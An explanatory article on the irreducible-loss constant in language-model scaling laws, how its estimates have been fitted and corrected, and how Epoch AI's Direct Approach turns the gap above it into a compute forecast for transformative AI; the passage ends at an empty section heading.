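# Irreducible loss in neural scaling laws and its use in forecasting AI capabilities

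## Cross-entropy loss, entropy and the constant term in scaling laws

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The main measure developers track during training is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token, averaged over real text. A lower loss means better prediction. As developers increase the model size, training data and computation together, the loss falls along a smooth curve, and a formula fitted to that curve is called a scaling law. Many of these formulas include a constant, called the irreducible loss or floor, that the loss approaches but never crosses, however large the model becomes.

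Researchers often interpret the floor as the entropy of human text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. On that reading, the gap between a model's loss and the floor measures how far the model's predictions are from those of the process that generates human text. The research group Epoch AI has based a forecast of transformative AI on this gap, so the forecast depends on both the floor's value and its interpretation.

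### Surprise, entropy and wrong probabilities

The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. An outcome assigned a probability of 1 has zero surprise, and one assigned a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of about 4.6 nats.

A predictor that assigns 50% to each side of a fair coin has a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, on every toss. No predictor can average less, because earlier tosses don't help predict the next one. This minimum is the coin's entropy. A predictor that assigns 80% to heads and 20% to tails has a loss of 0.223 nats on heads and 1.609 on tails. Each comes up half the time, so its average loss is 0.916 nats. This is 0.223 nats above the entropy, and the excess comes entirely from the wrong probabilities.

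The same split works for any source. Write p for the true distribution and q for the predictor's. The cross-entropy is the surprise under q, averaged over outcomes that p generates:

H(p,q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Subtracting and adding Σ p(x) ln p(x) gives

H(p,q) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p||q)

H(p) is the entropy. It does not depend on q, so improving the predictor cannot change it. KL(p||q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra surprise from predicting with q when the true distribution is p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. For the coin, the cross-entropy of 0.916 is the sum of the entropy, 0.693, and the KL divergence, 0.223.

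Entropy depends on the source of the data. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, the 80/20 predictor would be optimal and its loss would be 0.50 nats. Similarly, the lowest achievable loss on one collection of text may not be the lowest achievable on another.

### From coins to text

Each token depends on the tokens before it, so the relevant entropy is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next token given the preceding ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) expresses the floor in this form, as uncertainty that comes from information absent from the input. The floor therefore depends on how much context the model receives. Conditional entropy falls as the context grows, and *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts scaling exponents from two statistics, one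 of which is the speed of that fall. As the context grows without limit, conditional entropy approaches the entropy rate. A model limited to a few hundred characters of context has a floor above the entropy rate, however good it is.

Unlike the coin's p, the probabilities behind text are unknown. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, go further and argue that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because no true generative model exists from which to compute it. They also work out the case of an artificial bigram source, which avoids this difficulty because a fixed table gives each token's probability based only on the token before it. If a learner estimates that table by counting pairs in D tokens of training data, its expected loss is E + B/D plus smaller terms, and the derivation shows that the constant E is exactly the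 entropy of the source. For human text, researchers have to estimate the constant by extrapolating from measured losses. Three papers between 2020 and 2022 did this in different ways.

### Power laws with no constant

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the network design behind most language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a separate power law for each resource, to hold when the other resources are not the bottleneck:

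L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

Kaplan and colleagues give separate formulas for the loss as a function of the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and optimally allocated training compute C. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. None of the formulas has a constant term, so the loss in each approaches zero as the resource grows. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data, but wrote that the trends must level off, "since natural language has non-zero entropy".

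The Kaplan team's own fits also contradicted each other at large scale. They estimated that using compute efficiently means putting most of any increase in compute, C, into a larger model, so that training data grows only as C^0.26. With that growth, the data law has the loss falling roughly as C^−0.03, while the compute law has it falling faster, as C^−0.05. The compute law therefore eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, and at least one of the trends has to fail before then. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop-days (close to 10^24 FLOP, or arithmetic operations), a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token.

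They then conjectured that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the entropy per token. This is weak evidence for a floor, because two lines with slopes of 0.03 and 0.05 are nearly parallel, and a slight error in either slope moves their crossing a long way. Kaplan and colleagues called the numbers "highly uncertain" and allowed an order of magnitude in either direction. The 1.7 figure also depends on how they split text into tokens. At their 1.4 tokens per word, 1.7 nats per token is 2.4 nats per word, and a vocabulary of longer tokens would give a higher number per token for the same text.

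### A constant for images, video and mathematics

Later the same year, many of the same researchers added the missing term. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on images, video, captioned images and computer-generated mathematics problems, and fitted

L(x) = L∞ + (x0/x)^α

where x is usually model size or compute. They named L∞ the irreducible loss and the power-law term the reducible loss. For images of 8×8 pixels, the trend in model size gave a constant of 3.12 nats per token and the trend in compute gave 3.13. For 32×32 images the two values were 2.20 and 2.21. Agreement this close is decent evidence that the curves really do flatten where the formula puts the plateau.

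Henighan and colleagues interpret L∞ as the entropy of the data and the reducible loss as the KL divergence between the data and the model. The identity above holds for any model of any size, but the scaling law is an empirical fit, and its two terms match those in the identity only if the KL divergence approaches zero as models grow. If transformers could never get closer to the true distribution than 0.1 nats, the curve would flatten at the entropy plus 0.1, and we could not tell from the fit that 0.1 of the plateau was KL divergence. Henighan and colleagues explicitly assume that, given unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute, "an infinitely large transformer could model the data distribution exactly".

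The paper's mathematics results show that a fitted constant can contain something other than entropy. The answer to each problem follows from the question, so its entropy is zero, as the paper notes. Yet the fitted constant was 0.28 nats per token for model size and 0.14 for compute. This may be partly because the test problems were harder than those in training, and some loss on such problems can persist even when the training loss goes to zero.

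Henighan and colleagues fitted no constant term for language. They wrote that even with results from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, they could not yet meaningfully estimate the entropy of natural language.

### The Chinchilla formula

The number that most later discussion relies on comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to model size and data together:

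L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula comes from comparing three predictors: an ideal one that knows the true distribution, the best transformer with N parameters, and the transformer a developer actually gets from a single pass over D tokens. The ideal predictor's loss is E, which Hoffmann and colleagues said "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". A/N^α is the gap in loss between the ideal predictor and the best transformer of size N, and B/D^β is the further loss from limited data and training. Because A/N^α goes to zero as N grows, the formula builds in Henighan's assumption.

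The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a large model, Chinchilla, to test their advice on how to spend compute. It has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7×10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4×10^12)^0.28

L = 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats per token

The irreducible term, 1.69 nats, makes up about 87% of the 1.94-nat loss. A loss of 1.94 nats equals the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.69 nats equals that of choosing among about 5.4.

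The value of 1.69 is close to Kaplan's 1.7 but does not confirm it. The two teams used different text and different tokenizers, so equal values per token do not mean equal entropies. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the fit and revised the 1.69 to 1.82.

### Why small falls in loss can be large

Because the irreducible term E makes up so much of the loss, percentage changes in the total are misleading. Suppose a developer makes Chinchilla ten times larger and trains it on ten times more data, which takes about a hundred times the compute. With the published values, the model-size term falls from 0.083 to 0.038 and the data term from 0.163 to 0.086. The total loss falls by 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81, while the reducible loss falls by half, from 0.25 to 0.12. If E is the entropy, the reducible loss is the model's remaining error, and the developer has removed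 half of it.

Kaplan and colleagues made the same point with a thought experiment. If random tokens were added to the training text, the loss would rise by a constant that no model could remove. Any given improvement would then be a smaller fraction of the total, although the models had learned just as much about language. If the noise added 10 nats per token, the 6% drop would shrink to 1%. They concluded that distance from the noise floor would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in that distance might mean a significant gain in quality. Henighan and colleagues found some support for this with images, where classification kept improving as the loss neared its floor.

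The irreducible loss also helps explain why published exponents differ so much. If only the reducible loss follows a power law, the apparent exponent of the total loss is the reducible loss's exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the total. An exponent of 0.15 on the reducible loss looks like 0.05 on the total when a third of the loss is reducible, and like 0.02 at Chinchilla's 13%. Extending a straight line from the early part of such a curve on a log-log plot therefore overestimates later improvement. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, compare Kaplan's exponent of 0.057 for loss against compute with Chinchilla's 0.178 for reducible loss. They attribute the difference to the missing constant, Kaplan's smaller models and the way Kaplan counted parameters, and recommend including a constant in future fits. Barkeshli and colleagues found that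 leaving it out can understate exponents by more than a factor of two.

The best-known practical use of the constant term is OpenAI's forecast of the final loss of GPT-4 (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reconstructs the data points from the published graph and fits them with and without the constant. A pure power law gives an exponent of 0.067 and explains 96% of the variation, while adding a constant raises the exponent to 0.120 and explains 99.99%.

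A constant clearly helps the formula describe the curve, but its value is harder to estimate. E is the predicted loss for a model with infinite parameters and infinite data, which is the furthest the formula can be extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula fits Hoffmann's full data well but predicts held-out runs less accurately the further their compute is from that of the runs used for fitting. The estimate also depends on the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits both the Chinchilla formula and a rival called Farseer to models of computer code. The Chinchilla curve levels off at a substantial constant, while the Farseer curve falls almost to zero.

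Estimates from newer models put the floor even closer to the measured loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte with 512 bytes of context. The lowest loss it measures with that much context is 0.638, from Moonshot AI's open model Kimi-K2-Base. The floor would then be 93% of the loss, and an error of 0.02 in the floor would change the gap between them by nearly half.

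## Whether the fitted constant measures the entropy of language

A fitted constant of 1.69 nats gives the entropy of text only if the measured losses determine the constant precisely, the formula stays correct far beyond the largest models in the fit, and the limit depends on the language rather than on how the researchers set up their experiment.

### How precisely the data determine the constant

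Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish the losses of their individual runs, but one of their charts shows each run as a dot whose position gives the model size and compute and whose color gives the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs from that chart and refitted the same formula. The color scale has only 256 shades, so each recovered loss is accurate to about 0.01. They set aside five runs that had very little training data for their model size, because the formula described those runs badly. The other 240 gave

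L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The standard error of the constant is 0.03, so Hoffmann's 1.69 is about four standard errors too low.

Two mistakes explain the difference. First, the Hoffmann team's optimizer, the program that adjusts the formula's parameters to match the data, stopped before it reached the best fit. This happened because the team had averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers too small, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. Second, the team rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. That exponent acts on more than a trillion tokens, so the rounding alone raises the data term at Chinchilla's size from 0.142 to 0.163. The corrected formula also agrees with the team's other two methods, which is a good reason to prefer it. All three imply training on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla,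 whereas the published formula implies about 70.

For Chinchilla itself (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), the unrounded formulas give these values in nats per token:

| Fit | Constant | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.23 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.82 | 0.16 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 1.89 | 0.12 | 2.01 |

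The first two fits differ by less than 3% in total loss but by about 30% in reducible loss, the part Epoch's forecast depends on. Restoring the five excluded runs lowers the reducible loss by roughly another fifth, although those runs are only 2% of the data.

The constant is this sensitive because it trades off against the exponents. As the constant rises from 1.69 to 1.82 to 1.89, the data exponent rises from 0.28 to 0.37 to 0.45. Over the range that researchers have measured, a curve that falls quickly towards a high floor looks much like one that falls slowly towards a low floor.

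The standard error of 0.03 covers only some of this uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained it by refitting the formula 4,000 times, each time to 240 runs drawn at random, with repeats, from their data. It measures how much the constant would vary with a different sample of runs, assuming that the formula is right. Even if it is, one standard error is about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

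### Whether the formula holds beyond the data

The main evidence for a constant is that loss curves bend on a log-log plot, where a pure power law would be straight. But a curve can also bend because its exponent changes with scale, and then the loss may have no floor above zero.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built an artificial example of this kind. Their true curve is a power law that falls towards zero, with an exponent that drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along. They drew ten noisy points from it and fitted the usual power law plus a constant. Two fits whose errors were within 0.12% of each other disagreed by a factor of 75 about the compute needed to reach a given loss at 300 times the largest compute in the data. At that scale, all the fits with errors within 1% of the best fit's predicted a loss between 0.12 and 0.24, whereas the true loss is about 0.045. These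 fits all matched the change of slope with a nonzero constant, as if the loss were approaching a floor. The example was designed to be ambiguous, so it doesn't show how often real data behave this way.

They also examined four real collections of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and Meta's runs for Llama 3. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to each collection by the standard procedure, then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the collection, the fits' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of that spread comes from poor optimization, since the standard procedure left an error between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei compare predicted losses rather than constants, but the constant is the predicted loss at infinite scale,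 and fits whose predictions already differ at 300 times the largest compute are unlikely to agree at larger scales.

The choice of formula affects the fitted constant even more than the choice of parameters. *Scaling Laws for Code* fits two formulas to the same 117 runs on code. The Chinchilla formula gives a constant of 0.219 nats per token, while Farseer, whose exponents change with model size, gives a limit of less than a millionth of a nat. Their average errors were 1.03% and 0.82% respectively, so the fits give little reason to choose between a substantial floor and almost none.

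The researchers tested both predictions by training three more models, each with more compute than any of the 117 runs. Farseer missed by 0.1% to 1.0% and the Chinchilla formula by 1.7% to 3.5%, each time predicting too high a loss. The best of the three models had a loss of 0.254. The Chinchilla formula implies that further scaling could remove only about 0.03 of that, while Farseer implies that it could remove nearly all of it.

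Farseer's success on these runs does not make its limit believable. Its published coefficients imply that a model with between one and two trillion parameters and unlimited data would have a loss of about 0.01 on code it had never seen. Such a model would assign a probability near 1 to nearly every correct token, including those in the names and comments that programmers choose freely. The paper's theoretical argument for a limit near zero is also weak. It relies on the fact that almost every 4,000-token passage in a finite corpus occurs only once and so determines the next token. A large enough model could memorize the training corpus, but the researchers measured the loss on a separate private codebase, where that would not help.

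Barkeshli and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the two-variable Chinchilla formula. They find that it often fits much worse than other methods, and note that it lacks a strong theoretical basis and conflicts with known results for some simple models. They prefer to fit a separate curve for each fixed amount of data or each fixed model size, and to fill in the gaps with a small neural network. Neither method estimates entropy. When the amount of data is fixed, the loss flattens at a level that includes the error from having too little data, and a network trained on measured losses has no reliable value at infinite scale. They also find that a power law plus a constant usually fits better than an exponential curve, with squared errors 5 to 100 times smaller. This supports the power-law shape within the measured range but doesn't show whether it continues beyond that range.

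### What the limit depends on besides language

Even if the formula were exactly right and the constant precisely known, the constant would still describe a particular mixture of text, tokenized in a particular way and predicted from a limited context.

The mixture matters because some kinds of text are much more predictable than others. If a tenth of a dataset with a floor of 1.82 nats per token were replaced with code whose floor was 0.22, the overall floor would fall by about 0.16. That is as large as Chinchilla's entire reducible loss in the corrected fit. (The two floors come from different tokenizers, so this is only a rough guide.) A change in the floor between training runs may therefore reflect a different mixture rather than a better estimate of the entropy of English.

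The effect of the tokenizer is easier to remove. Dividing the loss per token by the average number of characters or bytes in a token removes most of it, so comparisons between models should use loss per character or byte.

Context length is a harder problem, because changing the unit doesn't remove it. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how the entropy of the next token falls as the number of preceding tokens grows. They used TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. There are too many possible contexts to count directly, so they trained models on increasing amounts of data and recorded the loss at each context length. For short contexts, the loss levelled off as the data grew. The entropy estimated this way fell in proportion to n^−0.325 on TinyStories and n^−0.265 on WikiText, where n is the number of preceding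 tokens. On WikiText, each doubling of the context lowers the entropy by about 17%.

These measurements reach only a few tens of tokens. The decline must eventually slow if text has a positive entropy rate, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their power law without subtracting an entropy rate, so their exponents can't be used to determine where the decline ends. The loss that developers usually report is also an average over every position in the window, including early positions where the model has very little context, so its limit is higher than the entropy given a full window.

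The limit may also depend on the kind of model. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to Epoch's use of E, arguing that it describes only the limit of one architecture and one training regime. Matthew Barnett, who developed Epoch's method with Tamay Besiroglu and worked on the Chinchilla replication, replied that E approaches the true entropy if the class of models is rich enough, but conceded that the limited context window complicates this.

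Barnett's reply is correct as a conditional, and it is close to the assumption that Henighan and colleagues made about infinitely large transformers. However, "rich enough" describes what a network could represent, while E is fitted to the losses that networks reached in training, and training may never find the best parameters.

Cagnetta and colleagues provide some evidence for Barnett's view. They repeated their TinyStories measurements with several kinds of transformer, with Mamba (a neural network of a different design) and with infini-gram, which predicts by looking up matching passages rather than with a neural network. All of them approached the same curve of entropy against context length. Such different methods would probably not agree if the curve reflected the design of the model. But the agreement covers only short contexts and small, fairly simple collections of text, and architectures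 may well differ more when a model has to use information from thousands of tokens earlier.

### Estimates of the entropy of English

People were estimating the entropy of English long before neural scaling laws, usually in bits per character. The fitted constant of 1.69 nats per token is 2.44 bits per token, or 0.54 bits per character if a token averages about 4.5 characters. The corrected constant of 1.82 becomes 0.58 bits per character. At four characters per token, the two figures would be 0.61 and 0.66.

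Claude Shannon published the best-known early estimate of the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He showed a person a stretch of text and asked them to guess the next character until they got it right. The alphabet had 27 symbols, the letters and the space. People need fewer guesses when text is more predictable, so Shannon could use the number of guesses to calculate bounds on the entropy. With 100 characters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

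Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced guessing with betting in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978). Their subjects divided their capital among the 27 symbols at odds of 27 to 1. If a subject puts a fraction q of their money on the symbol that comes next, their capital is multiplied by 27q. After n symbols and a final capital of S (starting from 1), the estimate is

log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S

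Cover and King estimated the entropy of English at about 1.3 bits per character by having subjects bet on the next character of a text. Their estimate is the average surprise of a predictor that uses the subject's bets as its probabilities, so it is the same quantity as a language model's cross-entropy loss. A more skilled bettor wins more money and so gives a lower estimate.

Compression is a third way to measure the same thing. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, and the length of the compressed file in bits is almost exactly the predictor's total log loss in base 2. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM reached 1.75 bits per character with a model that predicted each word mainly from the two before it.

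Modern models do far better than all of these. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* gives two estimates of the floor. The first, the 0.593 bits per byte mentioned earlier, is for educational web text and short contexts. (For plain English, a byte is nearly always one character.) The second, 0.46 bits per byte, is for ordinary web pages from August 2026 and up to about 1,000 tokens of context. It is the best fit when five groups of models are fitted together with one shared floor.

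| Source | Bits per character or byte | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.6 to 1.3 | Bounds from human guesses |
| Cover and King | about 1.3 | Upper bound from human bets |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.75 | Upper bound from a word model |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | about 0.54 | Extrapolation |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | about 0.58 | Extrapolation |
| *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty*, educational text | 0.593 | Extrapolation |
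| Kimi-K2-Base, same text | 0.638 | Measured loss |
| *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty*, recent web text | 0.46 | Extrapolation |

Three of the extrapolations lie close together, between 0.54 and 0.59, though they concern different text and different context lengths, and two depend on an assumed token length. The 0.46 comes from the same paper as the 0.593 and is more than a fifth lower because both the text and the amount of context changed. The extrapolations are consistent with an entropy of roughly half a bit per character for ordinary English text, but they don't support a much more precise estimate.

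### Why the entropy could be lower

Because the KL divergence is never negative, a predictor's loss on unseen text is an upper bound on the entropy, and a better predictor gives a tighter bound. Betting and compression give upper bounds for the same reason.

No measurement gives a lower bound in the same way, because text that looks random to one predictor may be predictable to another. For example, the digits of pi pass the usual statistical tests for randomness. A predictor that doesn't recognize them has a loss of 2.3 nats per digit, while one that recognizes them and computes the next digit has a loss of zero. The entropy of language may therefore be lower than the lowest loss any predictor has reached so far.

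Shannon did obtain a lower bound, but he needed a strong assumption. Let q_r be the fraction of characters that the subject gets on the r-th guess. His bounds are

Σ r (q_r − q_{r+1}) log₂ r ≤ H ≤ −Σ q_r log₂ q_r

The upper bound holds for any consistent guesser, but the lower bound holds only for an ideal one, who always guesses the characters in order of their true probability. Someone who guesses in a worse order needs more guesses, which can raise the lower bound above the entropy. Shannon's 0.6 therefore may not be a true lower bound. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty* reports a best measured loss of 0.48 bits per byte on recent web text, so 0.6 cannot serve as a floor for modern models. This does not refute Shannon's figure for his own text, because the web text has a larger character set and the models had more context.

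A scaling-law constant relies on a different assumption, that the fitted curve continues unchanged to infinity, so it could be too high or too low. In the web-text fit, the statistical range for the floor originally ran from 0.38 to 0.51 bits per byte. A model had already achieved a loss of 0.48, so the researchers cut the range off there, but they have no similar check on the lower end.

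## Epoch's Direct Approach: from loss to human-like text to a forecast

In 2021 Matthew Barnett proposed forecasting human-level AI by extending the trend in language models' loss until it met the estimated entropy of human text. But under the Chinchilla formula, loss reaches the constant E only with infinite parameters and infinite data, so by Barnett's criterion human-level AI would take infinite compute. He concluded that a model must count as human-level when its loss is still slightly above E, and that he needed a way to work out how far above.

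Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, set that distance by asking how much text a judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from a human expert's. If the judge needs more text than a complete piece of work contains, they infer that the model can do the work. Epoch AI calls this the Direct Approach. Barnett and Besiroglu use scientific papers as the test because they think AI that could produce research indistinguishable from human research would probably be transformative, meaning that deploying it widely would bring change comparable to the industrial revolution.

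### How much text a judge needs

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the reducible loss, L − E, as the KL divergence between human text and the model. They combine it with the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. An ideal judge knows that a text comes from either a human expert or the model, and starts with even odds. The judge also knows the probability p that the human source gives each token and the probability q that the model gives it. After each token, the judge adds ln(p/q) to the log-odds that the author is human. If the text is human, the average addition is Σ p ln(p/q), which is the KL divergence. Evidence therefore accumulates at an average rate of L − E nats per token, although a single token can push the odds either way.

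Suppose the judge stops at 90% confidence. The odds are then 9 to 1 in one direction or the other, so the log-odds are plus or minus ln 9, or 2.197. A judge who is 90% confident is right nine times in ten, so the average evidence in favor of the truth at that point is

0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197 = 1.758

Dividing by the evidence per token gives the expected amount of reading:

tokens for an ideal judge ≈ 1.758 / (L − E)

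Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.25 nats on the published values, so an ideal judge would need only about seven tokens.

People are much worse at this. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for that with a slowdown factor, s, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than the ideal one. The result is what they call the model's k-performance, the average number of tokens a human judge must read to tell its output reliably from an expert's:

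k ≈ 1.758 s / (L − E)

Epoch illustrates the idea with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to recognize a program, and nearly all games are shorter than that, the program's play in any one game will usually pass for a grandmaster's.

### From a scientific paper to training compute

To turn this into a forecast, Epoch AI built an interactive model. It took the average paper to be 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens, and polled its own staff for the slowdown factor, which gave a median of 53.1. A model whose k-performance equals the length of one paper then needs

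L − E = 1.758 × 53.1 / 5,600 ≈ 0.0167 nats per token

This is about a fifteenth of Chinchilla's gap. The scaling law converts it into compute. Training N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and the cheapest way to reach a given gap is to divide it between the model-size term and the data term in the ratio β to α. On the published values, A/N^0.34 has to fall to 0.0075 and B/D^0.28 to 0.0091. Solving for N and D, and repeating the calculation with the corrected fit, gives:

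| | Published fit (Hoffmann and colleagues) | Corrected fit (Besiroglu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Training tokens | 4 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Training compute | 2 × 10^31 FLOP | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Extra compute to halve the gap | about 90 times | about 50 times |

This calculation uses only A, B and the two exponents, not E, but the fitted values of those four parameters depend on the fitted value of E. The corrected fit has a higher E and a reducible loss that shrinks faster with scale, so it implies that reaching the same gap takes about 120 times less compute.

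The last row of the table matters most for the forecast, because any error in the slowdown or the required length produces a much larger error in compute. Epoch's staff put the slowdown between 9.84 and 290 (the 15th and 85th percentiles). On the published fit, compute varies by a factor of more than a billion across that range alone. The default 80% interval for the required length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000, or nearly four papers. At that median, the published fit gives about 10^35 FLOP rather than 10^31. If the judge had to be 99% sure rather than 90%, the constant would be 4.5 instead of 1.758, and the compute would fall by a factor of more than 400.

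In *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis ran Epoch's original notebook with both sets of scaling parameters. The corrected fit moved the median arrival of transformative AI from 2054 to 2044, and the median compute requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. Restoring the five runs that Besiroglu's team had excluded moved the median arrival to 2040. The notebook and the interactive model use different assumptions, so the size of the shift is more informative than the dates.

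Convergence Analysis also varied the inputs that came from polls in the interactive model, which then had a median of 2033. Lengthening the required text tenfold moved the median to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076.

### Whether passing for human implies competence

Barnett and Besiroglu claim only that indistinguishability is sufficient for competence. A Go program can play superbly and still be easy to recognize as a machine, and a model might automate research in its own way long before it could pass for a human scientist. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore present their compute figure as an upper bound. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, thought they should have stressed this more. He described the output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

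However, the bound holds only if the judge would notice every defect that matters. In the worked example, an ideal judge would identify the model after about 105 tokens, which is shorter than most abstracts. The model goes undetected for a whole paper only because the human judge misses 98% of the evidence. That evidence may include harmless quirks, such as a slightly odd frequency of commas, as well as the mistakes that distinguish a sound paper from a plausible one. The slowdown factor also means that if people are worse at spotting machine text, a model needs less compute to count as transformative, although their poorer detection does not make it more capable.

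One reply is that Barnett and Besiroglu allow an arbitrarily strong judge, with tools and unlimited time. A stronger judge makes it much safer to infer competence, but it also lowers the slowdown towards 1 and raises the compute requirement, as in Convergence Analysis's run, which has a median of 2076. Epoch's slowdown of 53 is a guess about an ordinary expert, and using it gives an earlier date but makes the inference less safe.

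Science also requires experiments and data, not just writing papers. Barnett accepted this and said he was mainly trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long stretches of text. He did not defend the further assumption that transformative AI would follow, and called it questionable.

### Steady evidence and a constant slowdown

The formula for an ideal judge assumes that each token adds the same amount of evidence on average. Because each token in a text depends on earlier ones, Barnett and Besiroglu justify this assumption by modeling language as a stationary ergodic process. Stationary means that the statistics don't depend on where in the text one starts reading, and ergodic means that one sufficiently long sample is enough to estimate the statistics of the whole process. A theorem then guarantees that the average evidence per token converges to a fixed rate.

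They acknowledge that real language is neither, since a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back, but they consider the approximation useful. Sempere was less sure and wondered whether texts containing new scientific discoveries might break it. A scientific paper is a hard case for the assumption because the evidence that a model wrote it is probably spread unevenly through the text. A model could write a flawless introduction and then make a revealing error in one step of a proof, and averaging over all tokens would make that step look unimportant.

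Sempere objected more strongly to the slowdown factor. If judges always update too slowly by the same factor, they could estimate it and correct for it. He thought it more likely that people have an error rate, sometimes taking evidence for one side as evidence for the other. Barnett and Besiroglu have a partial answer in their second interpretation of the factor, which is that the judge responds correctly to some fraction of the evidence and doesn't see the rest. Judges can't correct for clues they don't notice. But this interpretation makes a constant factor harder to believe, because developers will probably remove the obvious clues first, leaving those that are hardest to see, while judges may gain experience and better tools.

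Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure of its source, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Epoch's model did not use such a measurement, but Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, made a rough estimate from an online game called "Human or Not?". Players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Liu estimated that they saw 30 to 50 tokens and guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time, which implies that they extracted 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. For a model with GPT-4's estimated compute, the published scaling law gives a gap of 0.14 nats per token. Dividing this gap by the evidence players extracted per token gives a slowdown of 5 to 14.

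This estimate is weak because the game used several different bots and the chats were nothing like scientific papers. The estimate also depends on the floor, because calculating the slowdown requires the true gap. With the corrected fit, the gap at GPT-4's compute is about 0.08, and Liu's range becomes roughly 3 to 8. Still, Liu's is the only estimate based on human judgments rather than a staff poll, and it is far below 53. With the published fit, a slowdown of 5 to 14 would raise the compute in the worked example by four to seven orders of magnitude.

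### Internet text in place of science

Hoffmann's models learned from general text, mostly from the web, but Epoch applies their scaling law to scientific papers. This is partly why Epoch called its inputs "illustrative and highly speculative". E drops out of the calculation, but A, B and the exponents remain, and they also vary with the kind of text. If the data exponent for science were 0.23 instead of 0.28, one standard deviation lower in Epoch's model, the compute in the worked example would rise about 4,000-fold. Nobody had fitted a scaling law to scientific writing that Barnett and Besiroglu could use, and Barnett said he would have preferred one.

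The amount of data is also a problem. The published fit requires about 30,000 times as many training tokens as Chinchilla used, and the corrected fit requires about 440 times as many. The formula assumes that all these tokens are fresh text of the same quality.

### Human text and machine text give different evidence

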